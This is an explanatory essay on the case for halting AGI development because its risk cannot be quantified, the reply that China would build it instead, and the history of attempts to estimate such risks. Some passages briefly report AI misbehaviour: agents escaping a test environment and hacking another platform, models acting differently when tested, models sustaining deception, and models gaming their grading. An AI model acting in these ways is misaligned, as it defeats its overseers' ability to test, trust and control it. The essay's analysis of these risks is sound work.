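# Halting advanced AI because its risks cannot be quantified, and the reply that China would build it instead

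## What do the two arguments say, and where did they come from?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Several of the world's largest technology companies are trying to build it, and some of their leaders have said that it could destroy civilisation. One argument is that the work should stop because nobody can say how likely the worst outcome is, and so nobody has the right to take the chance. The most common reply is that stopping would leave the technology to less regulated developers, above all in China. Both arguments became widely known in 2023, and by late 2026 campaigners had taken the argument for stopping to a San Francisco court.

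### Terms

Modern AI systems are neural networks, which consist of billions or trillions of numbers called weights. A computer adjusts the weights repeatedly until the network scores well on its training tasks, but nobody can interpret them. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) compares trying to do so to looking inside a brain for thoughts. A model whose developer publishes its weights is called open-weight. Anyone with enough hardware can run and alter it, and the developer cannot take it back.

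Compute means the chips and processing power that train and run AI models. Proposals for a halt often mention it because chips are physical objects that only a handful of companies can make. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, so the models that qualify change. OpenAI's GPT-4 was at the frontier when the public argument began in March 2023 and is now far behind it.

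Aguirre thinks "human-level AI" is too vague a definition of AGI because it doesn't specify which humans or which tasks. He defines full AGI as a combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence, each at or above the level of the most capable people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any person or organisation at nearly all intellectual work. One route to it is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their more capable successors. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, a September 2026 explainer for the Council on Foreign Relations, Connor Martin describes the worry that once models are more capable than their designers, the designers can no longer impose their will on them.

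People use "loss of control" for two very different things. One is the kind of incident that happened in July 2026, when hundreds of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a test environment at OpenAI and hacked into another company's platform. OpenAI recovered from it. The halt argument is about a permanent loss of control. A recoverable loss may be evidence that a permanent one is coming, but that is an inference.

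A halt is an open-ended stop to building more capable general AI, lasting until somebody has shown that going further is safe. A country can halt alone (a unilateral halt) or together with its rivals (a joint halt). A pause lasts for a fixed or short period. Pacing, which the heads of several American AI companies called for in September 2026, means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. People often call all of these a "pause", which causes misunderstandings. Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought* reports on a 2023 debate about pausing AI, after which one participant, David Manheim, concluded that many opponents had been arguing against a different proposal from the one supporters had in mind.

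### The argument for a halt

The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. AI companies are trying to build AGI and then superintelligence, and they may succeed.
2. If they succeed, the result could be a catastrophe: human extinction, or a permanent loss of human control over the future.
3. Nobody could undo such a catastrophe or learn from it.
4. The chance of catastrophe is not one that anybody is justified in taking.
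5. So work towards AGI should halt until somebody has shown that it is safe.

Nearly all the weight falls on the fourth step, and its defenders support it in two ways that are easy to run together.

Some say that the odds are known and terrible. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, wrote in TIME on 29 March 2023 that if anyone builds a superhumanly intelligent AI under present conditions, everyone on Earth will die, and that this is "the obvious thing that would happen". His reasons are that researchers do not know how to make an AI care about people, that they would have to succeed at the first critical attempt, and that no laboratory has a credible plan for doing so. He admits that nobody can calculate in advance which capabilities will arrive when, but he is confident about the outcome. His institute's *The Problem* (2024) reports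 that the institute's research scientists still expect an unprecedented catastrophe if smarter-than-human AI arrives this decade.

Others say the reason to stop is that the odds cannot be known. A risk is unquantifiable when nobody can give it a well-founded probability. The two lines of thought often appear together. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) argues that the answers will come only when it is too late to use them, but he also puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%.

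They need separating, because they need different premises. Suppose that carrying on without AGI counts as zero, that AGI going well would bring a benefit B, and that a catastrophe would bring a loss L. If the probability of catastrophe is p, ordinary expected-value reasoning favours building only when

(1 − p) × B > p × L.

If the probability of extinction, p, is 0.9, the benefit of building AGI has to be more than nine times as large as the loss. Hardly anyone thinks that AGI could be nine times as good as extinction is bad, so the everyday method of weighing risks is enough to rule against building it. If nobody can estimate p, that method favours neither building nor stopping.

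To get from "the odds are unknown" to "stop", then, the argument needs a rule for choosing under ignorance. Spelled out, the fourth step becomes three:

- Nobody can give a well-founded probability that AGI ends in catastrophe.
- When an act might cause an irreversible catastrophe of unknown probability, those who want to act must first show that it is safe.
- Nobody has shown that building AGI is safe.

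The middle claim is the rule. It is related to the precautionary principle, which environmental lawyers developed for threats that are still scientifically uncertain. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the principle has since spread to dangerous technologies in general, and applies it to the existential threat from AI.

Someone can accept that the odds are unknown without accepting that advanced AI must therefore be halted. Jake Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, points out that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and that no field has a track record of predicting one. Gold, an engineer who builds AI infrastructure, objects to researchers who frighten the public with percentages. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, says that he does not know how worried to be.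 Because the stakes are so high, he wants as many people as possible to think seriously about the question, which is a much weaker request than a halt. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) favors precaution and doubts that general intelligence is worth having in the long run, but it holds that the precautionary principle settles who bears the burden of proof and does not amount to a prohibition.

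Yudkowsky's version needs no special rule, but only people who share something like his estimate will find it persuasive. Disagreement over estimates doesn't affect the version from ignorance, but that version depends entirely on a rule that many thoughtful people do not accept.

### The China reply

The reply can also be set out in steps.

1. If the United States or its companies halt, others will carry on, above all China.
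2. Those others will succeed in building AGI.
3. They will be less careful in building it, or will misuse it once they have it.
4. So a halt would not lower the danger, and might raise it.

Someone can consistently give this reply while believing that AGI is dangerous, even if they put the chance of extinction at one in two. Everyone in the 2023 debate that Alexander describes thought AI was dangerous, including those who opposed any pause. One opponent, Nora Belrose, expanded on the third step. She predicted that the least safety-conscious researchers would move to laboratories in countries that had not paused, that the governments of those countries would invest heavily to get ahead while they could, and that illegal laboratories inside the pausing countries would rent hardware abroad.

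A commenter in *What are the arguments that support China building AGI*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a shorter, popular version of the reply, "China will, & then we lose". The commenter calls it one of the most common objections to slowing down, but doubts that it is true. The reply has also had official backing. In 2024 a US congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for AGI. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, quotes that recommendation in order to attack it. The same reply can be made about rivals other than China. Martin describes a fatalistic view in the AI industry that somebody will sooner or later invent whatever can be invented, which would make an indefinite stop impractical whoever the rival is.

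The third step contains two claims, and each depends on an assumption. A careless builder is more dangerous than a careful one only if care affects how AGI turns out, and a hostile government can misuse AGI only if it can control it. Yudkowsky rejects both assumptions for superintelligence built by present methods, which he says "can have no true owner". Aguirre likewise expects AGI to absorb power rather than grant it. If they are right, it makes no difference who builds it first. But this does not justify a unilateral halt, because their objection does not affect the first two steps. The rival would still build AGI and everyone would still die, though later.

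The strength of the reply also depends on what kind of halt is proposed. Alexander gives the example of a West that is on the verge of dangerous AI while China is two years behind. The West could then stop for very nearly two years, use the time for safety research, and still finish first. Alexander adds that nobody may know how large the lead is or when the verge has arrived. If one side halts indefinitely, any lead it has will eventually run out. A joint halt, if it holds, makes the reply's first step false, because China would have stopped too.

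### From the 2023 letter to the 2026 lawsuit

The exchange became public with the Future of Life Institute's open letter of 22 March 2023, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which eventually gathered 31,810 signatures. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. The laboratories were to use the pause to write shared safety protocols that would make their systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

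The letter says that developers should build powerful AI only once there is well-justified confidence that the effects will be good and the risks manageable. This principle places the burden of proof on the builder and, taken seriously, supports a halt of no fixed length, but the letter asked for only six months. It also addressed the problem of rivals by asking that the pause be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors", but the laboratories carried on training.

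Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little, and published his TIME article a week later. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armed forces. States would shut down large computing clusters, track every advanced chip sold, and cap the compute anyone could use for training, lowering the cap as algorithms became more efficient. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear war. In a later note he denied having proposed a nuclear first strike and said he did not expect governments to adopt the plan. China would need to see that the United States was trying to prevent a disaster, not gain an advantage.

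These demands show how much the known-odds version of the argument depends on the probability it assumes. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the article, one commenter thought the plan made sense for someone who put the chance of doom above 99%, but was "absolutely insane" for someone who put it below 20%.

Later proposals were more specific about what should stop. In March 2025, Aguirre proposed letting AI advance only up to set limits. He wants hard legal caps on the compute used to train and run AI, which security features built into chips would help enforce, and strict liability for developers whose systems combine high autonomy, broad generality and superior intelligence. Below the limits, companies could still build what he calls Tool AI, capable systems that stay under human control. He leaves open going further once people have the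 science and institutions to do it safely. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at Yudkowsky's institute drafted a treaty with a similar aim in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would halt dangerous advances and keep today's safe applications available.

Aguirre also helps to run the Future of Life Institute, which launched its Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. The one-sentence statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and the result controllable, and there is "strong public buy-in". The institute's announcement, republished as *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lists among the first signatories the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the political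 broadcaster Steve Bannon, and a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. More than 134,000 people have since signed. Another signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said the proposal was not a ban in the usual sense and only required adequate safety measures. This is again an argument about the burden of proof, but without a time limit. The statement does not specify who would impose the prohibition, or on whom, so the China reply applies directly to it.

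On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits asked a California court for something close to a halt in advanced AI development. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division as defendants. The nonprofits want two orders, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). One would stop the companies from developing or deploying anything more capable than their best systems on the day of filing. The other would stop them from letting AI systems conduct or direct research into more capable ones (recursive self-improvement).

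The plaintiffs use both versions of the halt argument in their complaint. They say that the companies themselves "assign terrifying and intolerably high odds" to disaster, and that the companies' systems are black boxes nobody can reliably control. Pascal Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, finds the evidence of real safety problems persuasive but objects to the second point, because nobody can predict aircraft or medicines with complete certainty either, yet societies manage them. He also doubts that showing a serious risk is enough to show that a court may suspend a whole line of technology.

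An order from a San Francisco judge would bind five American developers and nobody in China, so the suit seeks a unilateral halt. The federal government's position is close to the China reply. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, describes President Trump as favoring rapid development to keep the country ahead of competitors like China. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that his administration has declined to regulate on a large scale for fear of losing ground to China.

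### Where the two sides disagree

The two sides disagree partly about facts, including whether the risk can be estimated reliably, whether Chinese developers would carry on if American ones stopped, how far behind the Chinese developers are, and whether they are less regulated. They also disagree about whether, if both governments wanted to stop, each could verify that the other was keeping its word.

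The remaining questions are about whether each argument's conclusion follows from its premises. Being unable to quantify the risks does not obviously favour stopping, because carrying on might also prevent disasters that nobody can put a number on. The China reply does not obviously support a race either. Its four steps show at most that a unilateral halt would not make the world safer, and a further argument is needed to show that building AGI first would. The two arguments are also compatible, since building AGI could be a gamble that nobody is entitled to take and that no country can stop alone.

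## What does it mean to say that a risk cannot be quantified?

The argument from ignorance starts with the claim that nobody can give a well-founded probability that AGI ends in catastrophe. People do give probabilities, such as Irving's 50%, so the claim must be that these numbers lack something that the odds of a die roll or a house fire have.

### Knight's distinction

The usual account of unquantifiable risk comes from Frank Knight, an economist who wanted to explain why businesses make profits. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), he used "risk" only for cases where people know how often each outcome occurs in a group of similar cases. He called the other cases "uncertainty".

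The odds on a perfect die follow from its shape, so there is no need to throw it to find them. The odds of a house fire come from records of past fires. Such records can remove almost all the uncertainty. Champagne makers, for example, lose a steady share of their bottles to bursting, so they treat the loss as a cost, like labour, and pass it on to customers. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory has no odds of either kind, because no group of past decisions resembles this one closely enough.

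Knight did not think the line was sharp. Nothing is absolutely unique, so anyone who accepts a loose enough likeness can find a group of similar cases. He also insisted that the manufacturer will estimate the chances anyway, and will even estimate how far to trust that estimate. But he thought it "meaningless and fatally misleading" to treat the resulting fraction as an objective probability.

This helps the halt argument less than one might expect. Knight cared about measurable risks because people can pool them, as insurers do. For a single case, he wrote, there is "no difference for conduct between a measurable risk and an unmeasurable uncertainty". He thought few decisions really stand alone, and gave as the exception a decision that stakes a person's whole fortune or life. Human extinction is an extreme example of that exception, since nobody can pool the risk across many Earths. On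 Knight's account, then, whether anyone can measure the odds of extinction should make no practical difference.

### Ellsberg's urn

The best-known argument that it does make a difference is a puzzle about an urn of 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in a proportion you don't know. You win $100 if you draw a colour you bet on. Would you rather bet on red or on black? And would you rather bet on "red or yellow" or on "black or yellow"?

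Most people choose red in the first case and "black or yellow" in the second. Each choice seems sensible because it is the bet whose odds they know, but no single set of probabilities fits both. Someone who maximises expected winnings and prefers red to black must think that r > b, where r and b are the chances of red and black. If the same person prefers "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", they must also think that b + y > r + y, where y is the chance of yellow, and so that b > r.

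Daniel Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, concluded that nobody can infer meaningful probabilities from such choices, even roughly. He was arguing against the statistician Leonard Savage, who had proved that anyone whose preferences obey certain rules behaves as if they had a probability for every event. Ellsberg tried the bets on leading economists and statisticians. Some followed Savage's rules, while others broke them, felt guilty and reconsidered. Savage also broke them when Ellsberg last tested him.

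The urn example shows that thoughtful people treat unknown odds differently from known ones, even in a single draw, but it doesn't settle whether they should. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes a rival explanation by Al-Najjar and Weinstein, in which people suspect that whoever offers the bet has rigged it. That suspicion is often reasonable in ordinary life, and people who have it can still assign each outcome a single probability. Some experiments also find the pattern to be less common than its fame suggests.

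### Can't everyone just name a number?

Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, have a simple answer to all this. A person can always state a betting probability. Offer somebody a prize if people are still in control of their future in 2100, or the same prize if a ball drawn from an urn of 100 is not red. Change the number of red balls until the person doesn't care which offer they get. If that happens at ten, their probability of catastrophe is 10%. (The bet has to be on survival, because nobody could collect on extinction.)

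The condition in Section 1 under which expected value favours building AGI can be rearranged as p < B/(B + L), where B is the benefit, L is the loss and p is the probability of the loss. The Bayesian can add that a company that judges its gamble by expected value and builds AGI is acting as if p were below that threshold, even if it refuses to put a figure on p.

This is all correct, but it doesn't make the number well founded. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* explains that the Bayesian framework only requires a person's degrees of belief to be consistent with one another. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 90% can meet that requirement, and so can someone who puts it at one in a million.

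In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say that if they announced an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years, everyone would demand their evidence. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic from past cases or from a model of how the thing works, and that without either, the figure is a guess. Here, a "well founded" probability is one with either kind of support. Supporters of a halt won't like their conclusion, which is that governments owe the public a justification for burdensome rules and so should not let such guesses inform policy at all.

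### Ranges

A person can consider several probabilities for the same event instead of naming one number or refusing to name any. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests thinking of a person's beliefs as a committee, in which each member holds one exact probability that the evidence allows. For Ellsberg's urn, the members agree on the probability of drawing a red ball but disagree on the probability of drawing a black one.

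| Bet | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Red | exactly 1/3 |
| Black | anywhere from 0 to 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | anywhere from 1/3 to 1 |
| Black or yellow | exactly 2/3 |

Someone who gives extra weight to the low end of each range will make the popular choices, picking red over black and "black or yellow" over "red or yellow".

Andrew Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, applies a related method to AI. Suppose you have seen only three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six faces has a star, so Lohn sets your "Belief" in a star at 1/6. Up to four faces might have one, so its "Plausibility" is 4/6. If you had to give a single probability, you might say 1/3, because one of the three faces you have seen has a star. That figure leaves out the gap between 1/6 and 4/6, which exists because you haven't seen the other three faces.

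Somebody who says that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 25% might have complete information, with a quarter of it supporting catastrophe and three quarters against it. Or they might know almost nothing, with 0.1% support for catastrophe, 0.3% against and 99.6% ignorance. Both people report 25% under Lohn's formula, but the Plausibility of catastrophe is 25% for the first and 99.7% for the second.

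The problem gets worse when analysts combine opinions. Two independent experts might be 15% and 20% confident of catastrophe. If the rest of each opinion is ignorance, their combined Belief in catastrophe is 32%. If the rest is evidence against catastrophe, one standard rule gives 4%. Lohn admits that the rules for combining opinions can give strange and conflicting results, and that the new figures are still attempts to "quantify the unknowable".

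A range is harder to justify for AI than for Ellsberg's urn. The ends of the urn's range come from counting balls, and nobody has done the equivalent count for AGI. Anyone who gives a range of 1% to 50% needs a reason why the true figure could not be 0.01% or 90%, and finding that reason is about as hard as finding a single number. Without such a reason, the range should run from near 0% to near 100%, which amounts to saying that we don't know.

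### Not measured, not yet measurable, or never measurable

"The risk cannot be quantified" can mean three things:

- nobody has measured it;
- nobody can measure it with present knowledge;
- nobody will ever be able to measure it.

The right policy depends on why the risk cannot be quantified. If the risk could be measured but nobody has done it, the remedy is to measure it, and a short pause might be long enough. If the necessary science doesn't exist yet, a six-month pause is unlikely to help, and the natural demand is a halt until it does. If nobody could ever measure the risk, a halt that waits for the measurement would never end, and its supporters should call it a permanent ban.

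Some arguments that nobody will ever measure the risk from advanced AI apply equally to risks that people already measure. Gordon Worley (2019), in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, argues that all reasoning about making AGI safe rests on some assumptions whose likelihood nobody can adequately assess, because knowing anything reliably requires already knowing something else reliably. If he is right, the same is true of reasoning about bridges. Worley recommends choosing the assumptions that do the least damage if they turn out to be false, and doesn't conclude that work on AGI safety is hopeless.

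### Two calculations that worked

Engineers estimate the risk of a nuclear meltdown even for reactors that have never had one. They list the ways an accident could begin, work out which safety systems would have to fail, and multiply the failure rates. Suppose a certain pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation, and the emergency pump and its backup each fail once in 100 attempts. Then all three failures should coincide once in 10 million years. Engineers can make this estimate without a past meltdown to study because parts such as pumps fail often enough for them to keep records.

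Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. If one in ten of the first pump's failures has a cause that also disables the backup, such as a flood, the risk of losing both pumps is about eleven times the calculated figure. At Fukushima in 2011, a single tsunami knocked out the main cooling pumps and most of the backup generators. So a risk calculation can be badly wrong, but engineers can say which assumption failed and correct it.

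The other calculation is closer to the AI case, because the feared outcome was the end of the world. During the Manhattan Project, Edward Teller worried that the heat of an atomic bomb might set off runaway fusion in the atmosphere, as Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* recounts. Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical division, found unjustified assumptions in Teller's figures. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Bethe said in 1982 that he "didn't believe it from the first minute". But Bethe (1946) wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the concern was "very well taken" and needed detailed examination.

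Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the calculation in 1946, a year after the first test. Nitrogen nuclei in the air release energy when they fuse, but very hot air also loses energy, mainly as radiation that escapes through the surrounding atmosphere. A nuclear fire can spread only if the gain exceeds the loss. Where the physicists lacked data, they chose the assumption that made the danger greatest, such as that nitrogen nuclei fused every time they collided at high energy. Even so, they calculated that at every temperature the losses "always overcompensate the gains", as quoted in Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. The narrowest margin was about 1.6 to 1, at a temperature that no bomb then under consideration could reach.

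The three physicists mentioned the remote possibility that the air might burn in some less simple way, and they called for more work. They compared two quantities and showed that one was larger even on pessimistic assumptions, without giving a probability of catastrophe. This matters for the halt argument because it means that somebody could show that a technology is safe without estimating the probability of disaster.

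The 1946 report gives no probability of destroying the Earth, and a comparison of energy gained with energy lost would not produce one. Many people nevertheless believe that the Manhattan Project calculated the odds. The story comes from the novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed the physicist Arthur Compton in 1959. In her account, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculation came out slightly lower. Some retellings give one in three million, which is nine times smaller. The figure of three in a million looks like the kind of guess Narayanan and Kapoor warn about, one that carries the authority of a calculation.

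In May 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, asked AI companies to do as the bomb's designers had done and calculate the probability of losing control of superintelligence before releasing it. He called this probability the "Compton constant", and hoped that if several companies arrived at similar figures, governments would find the political will to agree on safety rules. Asking companies to show their reasoning is sensible, but the constant is named after Compton's probability estimate, which is the weakest part of the history. The energy comparison is what reassured the physicists, and they could make it because they already understood how nuclei react and how hot gas radiates.

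### What AI lacks

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so there are no past cases to count. Narayanan and Kapoor look at proposed substitutes, such as animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. They find that we can't learn much from any of these about whether people would lose control of a superintelligent AI.

Some risks can be quantified even though nobody has seen the catastrophe happen. No asteroid has caused a global catastrophe in historical times, but astronomers can estimate how often one should. They have observed thousands of small impacts, they know how frequency falls as size increases, and they can extend that relationship to larger impacts that nobody has seen. There have also been small losses of control over AI, including the escape from OpenAI's test environment in July 2026, but there is no known relationship between these and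 permanent ones. A hundred incidents that people recovered from might mean that disaster is close, or that people are good at recovering.

Developers can measure how well a model scores on its training tasks, but they have no theory that lets them derive from the score what the model will do in situations unlike those tasks. A superintelligence would create many such situations. Reactor analysis therefore doesn't carry over to AI. An analyst can draw a similar diagram, with a harmful goal in place of a reactor's broken pipe and a monitoring system in place of its pump, but there are no records from which to fill in the rates. The failures would probably not be independent either, because a model clever enough to defeat one safeguard may well be able to defeat the next.

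Testing could supply some of the rates, but an AI system, unlike a pump, may behave differently when it is tested. If a model can distinguish a test from real use, it might behave well only in the test, and a thousand good results would then be little evidence of what it will do afterwards. Lohn makes a related point about an experiment in which models that had started a deception kept it up 85% of the time. Experts cannot learn from that figure when a model would start deceiving people in the real world, or how society would respond.

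These are strong reasons to think that nobody can measure the risk now, but they don't show that it can never be measured. Researchers might learn to read a model's goals from its weights, or discover laws that connect training to behaviour. Lohn thinks experiments are already turning a little of the ignorance into measurable randomness.

### Is advanced AI unpredictable in principle?

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues for the stronger claim by contradiction. If you could predict every action of a system more intelligent than you, you could do what it would do in any situation, which would make you at least as intelligent as it is. That contradicts the assumption that the system is more intelligent, so nobody can predict every action of a smarter agent.

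In Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, Tamlyn Hunt takes Yampolskiy's work to show that AI will become inscrutable and therefore uncontrollable, and that its development should stop.

The argument may well establish its conclusion, but that conclusion is narrow. A weak chess player can't predict the moves of a strong chess program, or the player would be just as strong, but can predict with great confidence that the program will win. Similarly, knowing whether humanity survives requires predicting only one very general feature of the result, not every action of a superintelligence.

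It is also possible to estimate the probability of an event accurately without being able to predict particular cases. Insurers don't know which houses will burn, but they can estimate how many will. Yampolskiy's argument therefore can't by itself show that the risk is unquantifiable.

The prediction that the chess program will win relies on knowing that it is trying to win, and nobody can yet be sure what a trained AI system will try to do. This is more worrying, but it comes from the same missing theory of training, a gap in present knowledge that Yampolskiy's argument does not show to be permanent.

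Yampolskiy also talks as if the odds can be estimated. According to Hunt, he said that safety research might raise the chance of aligned and controllable AI from 1% to perhaps 2%. Hunt himself guessed that it might rise from one in a trillion to two in a trillion. The two men agree that nobody can predict what advanced AI will do, but their figures differ by a factor of ten billion.

### Does it help that the risk depends on how AI is built?

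Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the size of the risk from AI depends on what developers and governments do. It depends on how carefully a company trains a model, how well it can see what the model is doing, and whether it is willing (or required) to hold the model back when something looks wrong. He says people sometimes imagine building AI as rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice", with a fixed probability of disaster, and he thinks this is fundamentally wrong. With the right choices, he says, people can make the risks "very small".

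Amodei runs one of the companies that a halt would stop, but the objection is good. Asking for *the* probability of an AI catastrophe is odd in the same way as asking for the probability of a meltdown without saying which reactor. The question is more likely to be answerable if it specifies the system, how it was trained and what safeguards it is kept under.

For the world as a whole, though, the risk is harder to quantify because it depends on choices. Suppose careful development carries a 1% chance of catastrophe and careless development 20%. The overall risk is 2.9% if development has a 90% chance of being careful, and 10.5% if it has a 50% chance. Someone who knew the first two figures exactly would still have to predict how rival companies and governments will behave, a kind of forecast that Knight thought had no objective odds.

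Nobody knows the first two figures. In terms of Lohn's die, Amodei argues that the builders can choose what goes on the faces. That is an advantage over an ordinary gamble only if they can check the faces before they roll. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but this promise is only as useful as the company's ability to find that out in time.

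## What happens when people try to put a number on the risk?

Many people have put a probability on the risk in surveys, in a tournament with prize money, and in public statements, though nobody has the records or theory needed for a well-founded estimate. Their numbers differ enormously, partly because they disagree and partly because they answered different questions.

### Surveys of researchers

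*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the largest survey of this kind, which 2,778 published AI researchers answered in 2023. The survey had four differently worded questions about outcomes as bad as human extinction, and each person received two of them. On all four, most respondents put the chance at 5% or more. Depending on the question, 38% to 51% put it at 10% or more.

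One version asked how likely it is that future AI advances will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The mean is so much higher because a minority gave very high answers. Eight answers of 5% and two of 61%, for example, would produce the same median and mean. So "AI researchers say 5%" and "AI researchers say 16%" can both be accurate reports of the same survey, but neither describes a view that the field shares.

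Another version specified that the same outcome was caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, and the median rose to 10%. The two medians are inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could lead to extinction, and extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction by any route. The second wording probably makes the disaster easier to picture.

Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a slightly altered version of the first question to the audience at a Harvard event on the subject. Before the event began, their mean answer was 50.5%. People who attend such an event are presumably more worried than most, though AI had also advanced a good deal since 2023. Similarly, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least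 about safety research were also the least concerned. Learning about the arguments may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to learn about them, and a survey taken at one moment can't distinguish the two.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, was an attempt to get better answers by having people argue. According to the organisers' *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, it brought together specialists in various dangers and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. They worked in teams, with prizes for accuracy and for persuading others. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the hope was that the specialists' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead the two groups to agree on good estimates, but they didn't converge.

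The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, with extinction defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the median was 12% among specialists and about 2% among superforecasters.

Part of this gap exists because the specialists were more pessimistic in general, not just about AI. When the organisers asked about extinction from any cause, the median specialist said 6% and the median superforecaster said 1%. The AI specialists also disagreed among themselves. A quarter of them put the chance of extinction caused by AI at 0.25% or less, and another quarter put it at 12% or more.

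Months of argument, with money at stake, changed few minds. In spring 2023 the organisers tried again with eleven people sceptical of AI risk and eleven worried about it, and found that many of their disagreements came from differences in worldview that go well beyond AI. This is what one would expect if the evidence is thin, because people who share their evidence and still differ by a factor of eight must be basing their estimates mostly on something else.

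### The newest panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, now runs a standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), with more than 300 experts, about 60 superforecasters and a sample of the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a round of questions from May and June 2026. The questions used the tournament's definition of catastrophe, the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and asked for separate estimates under two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks.

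| Median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| by 2100 | 2% | 10% |

This question is better than most because it separates how fast AI will advance from how dangerous fast progress would be. The panel's optimists and pessimists both thought faster progress would be more dangerous because it would leave governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come first and force people to act before a tenth of humanity had died.

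The panel was less divided about smaller harms. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The superforecasters were more worried on this question, with a median of 70%. Both groups put the chance of such an event by 2031 at about one in four.

Even careful surveyors can misreport the answers to their own questions. One early LEAP question asked panellists to predict other people's later judgements, but the Forecasting Research Institute at first reported the answers as ordinary probabilities. The institute corrected its report after readers pointed this out in the comments on *Introducing LEAP*.

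### What insiders said in autumn 2026

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was behaving responsibly. In the argument that followed, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), gave a personal estimate of more than a 10% risk of extinction within a decade, but judged current models to be low-risk (Center for AI Safety newsletter *AISN #81*, 2026).

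In November Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". His reason, according to Forbes Australia's report of the lectures, *'Sock puppets'* (2026), is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and he worries that the models are learning to game the grading.

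These statements are hard to set beside the survey results, because the outcomes and dates differ.

| Who, and when | Outcome | By | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | extinction | 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| AI specialists, 2022 | extinction | 2100 | 3% (median) |
| AI researchers, 2023 | extinction or permanent disempowerment | no date | 5% (median) |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | over a tenth of humanity dies | 2100 | 2% if slow, 10% if rapid (medians) |
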